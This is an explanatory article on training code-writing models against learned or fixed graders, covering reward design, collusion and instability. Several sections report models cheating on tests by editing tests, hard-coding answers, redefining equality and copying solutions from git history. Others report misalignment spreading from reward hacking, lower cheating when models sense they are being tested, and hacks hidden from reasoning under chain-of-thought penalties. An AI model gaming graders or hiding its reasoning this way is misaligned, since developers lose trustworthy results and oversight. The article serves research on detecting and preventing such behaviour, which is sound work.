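# Training code writers and code graders against each other: reward gaming, collusion and instability

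## How code is written, graded and rewarded in training

Large language models learn to write programs in two broad stages. They first learn to imitate existing text and code. Developers then give the model programming tasks, run the programs it writes, and adjust the model so that programs with good results become more likely. This second stage needs a way to score programs, usually a fixed list of checks prepared in advance. Since about 2025, several research groups have replaced or supplemented that list with a second learning system. This can be a model that writes the checks, a model that reads and judges programs, or the same model given a different instruction. The aim is to make training harder as the model improves, without people having to write every exercise, but two systems that learn from each other's output may drift together away from correct code.

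### Tests and correctness

A unit test pairs a program's input with the output the program should give. The tests for one task form a test suite. To grade a program, a computer runs it on each input and compares the result with the expected output. Nobody has to read the code, so the check is practical to repeat throughout training.

A suite covers only the inputs in it. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example of what that can miss. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates and in ascending order. ChatGPT's answer, reduced to its working lines, was roughly this:

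```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them. Its last line then turns the sorted list into a set, a Python structure that does not keep order, and back into a list.

| First list | Second list | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
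| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows come from HumanEval, a popular set of programming exercises, and the function passes them by luck. Only the fourth row exposes the fault. Python's standard implementation orders small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8, which has remainder zero, comes out before 1 and 6.

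Dijkstra said in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that testing can show that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Working programmers can cope with this limit because they also read the code and think about it, but a model in training has only the test result to learn from.

### Learning from a grade

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt and receives a number called the reward, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the established recipe for code is to have the model write a program, run the program on hidden tests, and give the reward if it passes. The model does not see the hidden tests while it writes.

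*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two common ways to turn test results into a reward. A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed. On all four rows of the table above, the faulty function earns a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.75; on the three original rows, it earns 1 under both. When a task is so hard that no attempt passes every test, the binary reward gives a model nothing to learn from. Partial credit gives it something to learn from, but Li and colleagues point out that it can favour a brute-force shortcut, or code fitted to the particular tests, over a nearly correct program whose one small mistake makes many tests fail.

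The reward then has to change the model. Many of the systems that train on code do this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task the model produces a group of attempts, and the method scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative one. Suppose the model makes eight attempts under a binary reward and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

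If all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight fail, as *F-GRPO* (2026) explains. These groups waste computation, and *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards them and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed results.

GRPO in its original form also limits how much the model changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by making a token more or less likely, and a penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself. Neither depends on whether the change is an improvement. Correctness affects training only through the reward, so if the faulty function passes the test suite, it gets the same positive advantage as a correct program would.

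### Writer, grader and setter

Research on these systems uses many names for three roles. The *writer* produces or repairs code; papers also call it the coder, solver, student, fixer or Code LLM. The *grader* is whatever decides the writer's reward. It can be a fixed test suite, a model that writes tests (a unit tester or Test LLM), a model that reads code and judges it, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. The *setter* invents the tasks and sometimes their tests; it is also called the proposer, challenger, teacher, conjecturer or injector.

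One model can serve in two of these roles. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) uses a single set of weights for teacher and student and changes only the prompt, so an update made for one role also alters the other. Self-play is training in which the opponent or partner is another learning agent, often the same model under a different prompt.

"Symmetric" here means that both sides learn from each other's output. A writer that learns from a fixed test suite is the one-sided case. Many papers use the term "asymmetric self-play" to mean that the two sides have different roles, so training of that kind can still be symmetric in the sense used here. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) used the term for two versions of one agent that learn from each other in a simulated world. One version, Alice, carries out a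 series of moves, and the other, Bob, must then undo or repeat them. Bob loses reward for every step. Alice earns the number of steps by which Bob's time exceeds Alice's, or nothing if Bob is quicker, and therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

### Why developers let the grader learn

Good tests are scarce because someone has to work out the right answer for every input. Liu and colleagues found that popular benchmarks often had fewer than ten tests per problem on average, and Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, put the typical number at three to five even in carefully curated sets. Fixed tests also don't get harder as the writer improves, so more of its groups consist entirely of passing programs. In those groups GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, even if some of the programs are wrong in ways the tests don't check.

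One alternative to training the grader is to generate many tests beforehand and keep the grader fixed, which works up to a point. Liu and colleagues automatically altered existing inputs, took the correct outputs from a reference solution, and made HumanEval's test suites eighty times larger. Chambon and colleagues had a language model write ten input generators for each problem and kept only the tests on which human solutions gave the same output. But both methods rely on programs that people have already written and checked, and Chambon and colleagues kept only 2,723 of their 12,275 problems after filtering. The larger test suites are also still fixed, whereas a grader that learns can target the mistakes the current writer makes.

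Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that a model can often write good tests for problems it cannot yet solve, because a test needs the right answer for only one input, not a general procedure. For example, a person can sort 6, 8, 1 into ascending order without writing any code. The argument is persuasive for small inputs but weaker when even one answer takes a long calculation, and such inputs are often the ones that separate a good program from a poor one.

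### What each side earns

When the second side is also trained, it needs its own reward. The schemes below are simplified, and working systems combine and adjust them. The solve rate is the fraction of a writer's attempts at a task that pass.

| Scheme | Outcome | Writer's reward | Other side's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Code passes the grader's test | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement | Code fails the grader's test | 0 | 0 |
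| Opposition | Code passes the grader's test | 1 | 0 |
| Opposition | Code fails the grader's test | 0 | 1 |
| Middling difficulty | Solve rate 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling difficulty | Solve rate one half | 0.5 on average | 0.25, the maximum |
| Middling difficulty | Solve rate 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agreement is the easiest scheme to run because it needs no answer key. Without one, though, it cannot distinguish code and tests that are both right from code and tests that share a mistake. Suppose a model misreads "in ascending order" as "in the order of the first list". For the last row of the earlier table, its function returns 6, 8, 1 and its test expects 6, 8, 1, so both get the full reward. This kind of correlated error is a particular danger when one model writes both the code and the test, because the same misreading can affect both. Agreement can also be rewarded without tests. *Survive or Collapse*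 (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward of k/n for an answer shared by k out of n attempts, whether or not the answer is true.

Training the writer and grader against each other removes their common interest. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the challenger aims to minimise the solver's reward, so it gains nothing from an easy question. But a grader with this aim can also succeed by writing a wrong test. If a sorting test pairs the input 6, 8, 1 with the expected output 1, 6, 9, every correct program fails it. This kind of training therefore needs a separate check that the tests are valid, and much of its success depends on how good that check is.

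The third scheme rewards setters according to the writer's solve rate, p. Jana and colleagues base the reward on p(1 − p), which is largest when the writer succeeds half the time. This suits GRPO because, for pass-or-fail rewards, p(1 − p) is the variance within the group, so the setter's reward is zero for exactly those tasks from which the writer would learn nothing. Other designs move the peak. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the highest reward for the hardest task the writer still sometimes solves. None of these formulas measures whether a task is worth solving. For example, guessing a coin toss always has a solve rate of one half. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that if a challenger can produce questions with the solve rate that earns it the most reward, whatever the solver does, it can get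 that reward while the solver stops learning.

### Anchors

In these bare forms, nothing in the table ties either side's reward to what the task requires. Doing so requires an anchor, a source of correctness that neither side can change. Wang, Yang and colleagues use human-written tests as the anchor, *Code-A1* uses a reference solution, and *Absolute Zero* uses the Python interpreter.

These anchors apply to different ranges of tasks. Running a program fully answers the question "what does this program print?" But running a function does not alone show whether it does what a written description asks, since the interpreter will also run an incorrect function. A reference solution makes it possible to check this on any valid input, but only for tasks that somebody has already solved. Anchors can also be wrong, even though training cannot change them. Liu and colleagues found errors in HumanEval's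 reference solutions.

### Gaming, collusion and instability

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the red block over instead of stacking it. Gaming requires only one learner and one flawed measure, so a code writer can game a grader that never changes.

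Collusion occurs when the writer and grader settle on behaviour that earns both of them reward while correctness suffers. *Code-A1* raises the concern that a single model writing both code and tests might produce tests so trivial that any code passes. Collusion requires no intent or communication between the two sides. It is enough that each follows its own reward and that both rewards favour the same behaviour. Unlike correlated error, which can be present before training begins, collusion develops through training.

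Training is unstable when it cycles, stalls or collapses instead of producing steadily better code. For example, if a test writer gets so far ahead that every program fails, all the programs in each group get the same reward and the code writer stops improving. This stall is called disengagement, and it can also begin when the code writer always wins. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes adversarial training as "notoriously unstable", and Pu and colleagues say that collapse in self-play is widely observed and poorly understood.

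The reward curve that developers watch during a run may flatten if training stalls, but it rises whether the models are making real progress, gaming the reward or colluding. Telling these three apart requires a score that wasn't used in training, such as results on held-out tests with answers that people have checked.

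## Code that games tests which do not change

Wrong code can pass a fixed test suite, and training then reinforces that code. Collusion isn't possible here, because the test suite earns no reward and never changes. Researchers in automated program repair ran into the problem of wrong code passing tests years before language models could write useful programs.

### Early lessons from program repair

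GenProg, a system that Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2009, searches for a fix for a faulty program. It deletes, copies or swaps lines to make many variants, keeps those that pass the most tests, and alters them again until one passes the whole suite. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) retell two stories about it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the other, the tests compared the program's output with correct output stored in a file, and one variant received a perfect score by deleting the file.

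A better test, such as one that pairs the input 6, 8, 1 with the output 1, 6, 8, would have rejected the empty list. But better tests don't help if the program can delete them. Krakovna and colleagues treat interference with the grading process, which they call reward tampering, as a special case of specification gaming. The defence against tampering is to keep the tests where the program can't reach them.

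*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) measured how often GenProg's repairs were correct. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real software, but only two of the 55 were correct. Because of errors in the scripts that ran the tests, most of the 55 did not give the right output even on the suite's own inputs. Most of the repairs amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct repairs as GenProg. A suite written to expose one bug may not check much else, so removing the code that contains the bug is often enough to pass.

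Unlike GenProg, which started over with each bug, a language model trained with reinforcement learning keeps what it learns, so a trick that earns reward on one task can reappear in the next.

### How gaming spread beyond code

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this carry-over in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on tests, either through made-up documents added to its training or through its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because such cheating would work on them. The model learned general tricks, such as ending the test run early with a signal that means success.

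Models that discovered the hacks went on to show misaligned behaviour on unrelated evaluations, according to the summary of the result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that the models cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to agree with the developers' aims, and tried to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat but not in tasks where the model acted on its own.

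Three remedies worked in the Anthropic experiments: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to exploit the tests, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the spread depends more on whether the model regards exploiting the tests as forbidden when it learns to do it than on the exploit itself.

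The study shows what can follow from gaming, but not how often a model would discover the tricks by itself, since the researchers supplied them. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect outside a company's production training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide such misalignment instead of removing it, so that it reappears when the context contains a trigger.

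### Tests that no correct program can pass

When a program passes its tests, somebody usually has to read the code to find out whether it solved the task or gamed the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks that a program can pass only by cheating. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects. A language model edited the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" edit changes a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. A "conflicting" edit keeps the original test and adds another with a different expected answer for the same input.

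For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the edited tests on the original human fix and on the unrepaired program, and threw out any edit that either one passed. The models could read and change the test files and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. The researchers instructed them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description.

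GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench it passed only 2.9%. Zhong and colleagues found four methods in the transcripts:

- editing the tests
- writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the answer it demands
- redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds
- counting calls to a function, so that the same input can get two different answers

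On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest. Giving models a way to stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and prevented edits, but models could still cheat in the other three ways. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate on conflicting ones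 from 33% to 38%.

These rates describe finished models, so they don't show how training produced the behaviour. They do explain why the usual training recipe hides its tests. Hiding them protects against models editing the tests or writing special cases for them, though a hidden suite with gaps will still accept some wrong programs.

### Current models

Results from 2026 vary widely between models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5 on the LiveCodeBench half of the benchmark. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers coding, mathematics, office work and other fields, found that frontier models in general are still highly prone to cheating.

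The most detailed figures come from ordinary benchmarks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to judge records of 3,810 passing attempts. They counted a violation only where the record showed how the model had got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that the act bore on the grade. These are the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects:

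| Developer | Model | Passed tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Sol | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The most common method was to find the reference solution in the project's git history, the stored record of past changes, where it was sometimes still available. This requires no clever programming.

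The fall in the latest models could partly be an artefact, because when a model stops cheating on a task it can't solve, it fails the task, which then drops out of the count. Luo and colleagues checked this and found that Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, so most of the difference remains. They still call the comparison descriptive, because access to the network and git history varied between runs. They also found that blocking the recorded route to a solution could leave another open, so they re-ran models on each repaired task and inspected the new passes.

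A model may also have a low cheating rate because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports cheating rates near zero for Fable 5.2 in most environments of a new benchmark, and about 10% on average. In one environment where it did cheat, adding a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour reduced its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but it is a reason to be cautious about low rates from the newest models.

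### When errors are random

Some wrong grades are inevitable, so developers need to know how many a training run can absorb. A grader can fail by accepting wrong programs or by rejecting correct ones. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Youden's index combines them:

J = TPR − FPR

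J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that tosses a coin, and negative if wrong programs pass more often than correct ones. A grader that accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J means for training with GRPO. Let p be the share of a model's attempts at a task that are wrong. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. With η for the learning rate, the wrong share then changes at the rate

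dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model produces both correct and wrong programs, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, wrong programs die out. If it is zero, the mixture has no tendency to change, and if it is negative, wrong programs take over. As long as J stays positive, a noisier grader slows learning but does not change where it ends, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". Late in training, if the rate of false rejections is constant and above zero, halving J doubles the time it takes to reach a given level of error.

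In experiments with a small model on Python tasks, Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the grades. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero, as the formula predicts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much noise in the grades matters within a realistic training budget. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP set. In their main experiment, each group of attempts had a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed. At reversal rates up to 20%, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training on clean grades. At 30% the loss was two points, and from 40% performance dropped substantially.

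Reversing the grades of a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so if fewer than half the groups are reversed, the average update still points in the right direction. Here J is 1 minus twice the reversal rate, or 0.6 at 20%. Errors in grading individual programs did more damage at the same rate, though only a few runs support that comparison. One likely cause is GRPO's scaling. If eight programs are all correct and the grader wrongly marks one down, that program gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas correct grading would give all eight an advantage of zero.

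Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Plesner and colleagues for a tolerance of up to 15% noise, but Plesner's group declines to set a general threshold. Their margin of error at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The problems in their study also came from people, whereas when a model invents its own tasks, a wrong grade can influence which tasks come next. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges the idea that training is robust to noise, arguing that supposedly noisy data in earlier work still contained correct answers.

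### When tests accept a common wrong program

The larger problem with applying these results to code is that a test suite's errors aren't random. A suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time. For example, the incorrect function from the first section for finding the common elements of two lists passes all three of the HumanEval tests shown there.

Suppose a model initially writes a correct program in 20% of attempts, the faulty set-based function in 30%, and some other wrong program in 50%. The three tests accept every correct program and the set-based function, but reject the other wrong programs. They therefore accept 30 of every 80 wrong programs, so J = 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. This is well above zero, and if the error rates stayed fixed, the model would end up writing only correct code.

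But the error rates change. The table shows the results of applying Rad and colleagues' idealised version of GRPO to these starting shares, treating each kind of program as a single choice.

| Attempts that pass | Correct | Faulty but accepted | Wrong and rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 28% | 62% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 99% | 17% | 82% | 1% | 0.01 |

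At first both accepted programs gain at the expense of the rejected ones, and correctness improves. The faulty function gets the same advantage as the correct program each time it appears, but it appears more often, so training reinforces it more. Eventually the faulty function displaces the correct program too. By the time 99% of attempts pass, the model is correct less often than when it started. The index has fallen almost to zero because the tests accept nearly all the wrong programs that remain.

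A grader that accepted any wrong program with a probability of 37.5% would start with the same pass rate and the same J, but its J would stay at 0.625 and the correct share would approach 100%. The outcome also depends on how often the model writes each program at the start. If the correct program had begun at 30% and the faulty one at 20%, the correct one would have come to dominate with the same three tests. A developer therefore can't predict from an average error rate measured before training whether correct or faulty code will dominate on a task.

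### What happens in practice

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such systematic errors on long sums with decimals, where a computer can always check the true answer. Random errors only slowed learning. A grader that wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format also only slowed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

Wrongly accepting answers was worse. When the grader accepted any answer close to the true one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, and progress stalled. Other graders in the study accepted any response containing a certain keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound working, and its performance levelled off below its potential. When the keyword was "python", the model began to write imitation Python code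 followed by an arbitrary number, and its true score collapsed almost to zero. The score could collapse even when the false-positive rate was very low at the start.

Zhang looked for the same effect using the gaps found in real test suites, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang also used the larger test set to score both groups on held-out problems.

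The original tests rewarded some wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger suite would have failed and confirmed that about 48% were wrong; two suites can also disagree because one of the tests is faulty. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on held-out problems. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

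This looks much better than the worked example, plausibly because the calculation treats one task in isolation. A real model learns many tasks with the same weights, and most of what it learns from sound tests pushes it towards correct code. Exploiting a gap in one task's tests also doesn't help it on other tasks. Zhang found no sign of a reusable trick, as all 55 wrong programs in the largest category of errors were different. The keyword "python", by contrast, earned reward on every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It replaced the correct answers to some problems in mathematics, science and graph theory with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most of the models tolerated this on up to 30% of problems, though some got worse at 50%.

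If the explanation is right, the main danger in a fixed test suite is an exploit that works across tasks, such as ending the test run early, redefining "equals" or reading the solution from the git history. Scattered gaps in the tests matter less. But Zhang's evidence comes from small models, short programs and a short run, and Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion beyond them.

### Detecting accepted errors

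Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. Let a be the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and h the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of correct attempts is a(1 − h). As training raises a, correctness falls whenever

a × dh/dt > (1 − h) × da/dt

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted programs are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more programs pass. In the worked example, the loss starts to exceed the gain when about 85% of attempts pass.

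Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't find this out from the grades alone. They compare two worlds with the same grader, one in which every accepted program is correct and one in which some are wrong. Training involves the same programs and rewards in both, so the developer can't distinguish them even with a complete training record. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct programs.

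Distinguishing correct code from faulty code that passes the same tests requires outside information about correctness. Moya and colleagues call each such check an audit. For example, an audit could run the faulty function on 6, 8, 1 and compare the output with a known right answer. In their experiments, which included a language model whose reward was rising as its correctness fell, using audits of only some responses to correct the training reversed the decline. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code, which suggests where to focus audits.

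Another possible source of information is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Plans to exploit a test often appear there, and developers may be tempted to penalise a model for writing them. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the effects in a small training run, which was not part of any production model.

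Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

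If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with those the model did not mention rising from about 11 to 46 and those it mentioned falling from about 89 to 80. That fall is far smaller than the 61% drop in vocabulary suggests. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

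## Evolved programs against evolved tests, 1990 to the 2010s

Tests that change in response to the programs can close the gaps in a fixed suite, provided that a test is rewarded for exposing a common fault. Hillis (1990) tried this in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, using simulated evolution, the kind of search that GenProg later used, to evolve the tests as well as the programs. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes this as the first successful use of co-evolution to solve a problem. In co-evolution, populations evolve in response to each other.

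### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis's programs were sorting networks. A sorting network puts numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator looks at two positions and swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. Five comparators are enough to sort any four numbers:

| Positions compared | 4, 2, 3, 1 becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
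| 1 and 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The challenge is to use as few comparators as possible. The best known network for 16 numbers had 65 comparators in 1962. Later designs reduced this to 63, 62 and then 60, a record that Green set in 1969 and that still stood in 1990.

It is feasible to check a network completely, because one that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any numbers. But a faulty network can do well on a random sample of inputs. Without its last comparator, the network in the table still sorts 12 of the 16 possible sequences of four 0s and 1s, failing only on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010.

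Hillis first evolved sorting networks for 16 numbers by scoring them on random inputs. He built in the 32 comparators with which most of the best known networks begin, but the best result still needed 65 comparators, as many as the 1962 design. The population tended to settle on a few imperfect designs that had to get worse before they could improve. After a few generations, almost every surviving network also sorted most of the random inputs, so the tests no longer helped to identify the better ones.

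He then added a second population, which he called parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 inputs. Networks and parasites occupied the same two-dimensional grid, and each network faced only the parasite at its own location. The network's score rose with the number of inputs it sorted, and the parasite's score was the number the network failed to sort. When a faulty design spread across the grid, the inputs that exposed it spread too, and the design lost its advantage. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparators, one more than Green's.

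These rewards are the opposition scheme from the first section, where the grader can win by writing a wrong test. Hillis's parasites couldn't do this because they supplied only inputs, and the computer checked whether the output was in order. The networks couldn't cheat either, because a comparator can only swap numbers, so any output in the right order was a correct answer. GenProg's sorting program, by contrast, could pass by returning an empty list.

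Hillis called the results preliminary. He also tried other ways of varying the tests but described only the parasites in detail, so the paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from evolving the tests against the programs and how much from simply changing the tests.

Pagie and Mitchell's *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* compared evolved tests with random ones. They evolved rules for a row of 149 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. Every cell repeatedly updates itself by the same rule, based on its own value and those of the three cells on each side. A good rule turns the whole row into whichever digit was in the majority at the start. In one set of runs, the tests were new random starting rows in every generation. In the other, the starting rows also evolved, and earned reward when a rule got them wrong. Evolving the tests produced a rule of the most sophisticated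 known type in 86 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for random tests.

The evolved tests worked by targeting a common shortcut. Many rules treated a long run of 1s as a sign that 1s were in the majority, and the evolved rows came to include such a run among mostly 0s, which random rows seldom do. But part of the difference may be due to the random rows being easy, since many had lopsided majorities, on which the shortcut works well.

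### Evolving ordinary programs

Sorting networks and rows of cells have simple rules for what counts as correct. In *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development*, Arcuri and Yao (2014) evolved small programs with loops, conditions and variables against evolving tests, so they needed a more general way to judge correctness. They used a formal specification, a logical statement of what the output must satisfy. For sorting, the specification requires that no element be greater than the next and that the output contain the same elements as the input.

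A specification can show that an answer is wrong without supplying the right one. If a sorting program turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 4, 2, 3, it has failed because 4 comes before 2. For each program and test, the computer scored how far the output was from satisfying the specification, with zero for a correct answer. Evolution favoured programs with low total scores across all the tests, and tests with high total scores across all the programs. As in Hillis's experiment, a test was only an input, so it could be wrong only if the specification was.

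Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, gives an example of why the tests should change. The task is to classify a triangle from the lengths of its sides:

| Sides a, b, c | Correct answer | a + b − c |
|---|---|---|
| 5, −2, 3 | 0 (not a triangle) | 0 |
| 4, 3, 6 | 1 (all sides different) | 1 |
| 9, 9, 16 | 2 (two sides equal) | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 (all sides equal) | 3 |

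The formula a + b − c passes all four tests but is unrelated to the task. It would fail a fifth test with sides 5, 5, 5, because it would return 5.

Arcuri compared random tests with evolving ones, running each version 100 times. In a third version, the evolving tests were in separate groups, each devoted to a different way of breaking the specification. To judge the final programs, Arcuri used 10,000 specially designed tests for each task and read the code of any program that passed them all. These are some of the results:

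| Task | Correct with random tests | Correct with evolving tests | Correct with specialised groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest element | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Classify a triangle | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Swap two elements | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Put two elements in order, given a swap function | 0 | 18 | 91 |
| Sort a list from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort a list, given a function that orders two elements | 97 | 97 | 86 |

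Evolving tests helped on some tasks, and they could also reveal failures that random tests missed. On the swapping task, 85 of the 100 runs with random tests ended with a wrong program that passed every test then in use, compared with only one run with evolving tests. Most of the other runs with evolving tests still failed to find a correct program, but the tests exposed the failure.

On the triangle task the pattern reversed. Wrong programs passed all the final tests in 72 runs with evolving tests and in none with random tests. Arcuri warns that evolving tests can become very similar to one another, which may have happened here. The specialised groups, which kept the tests more varied, reduced the number of such runs to 36.

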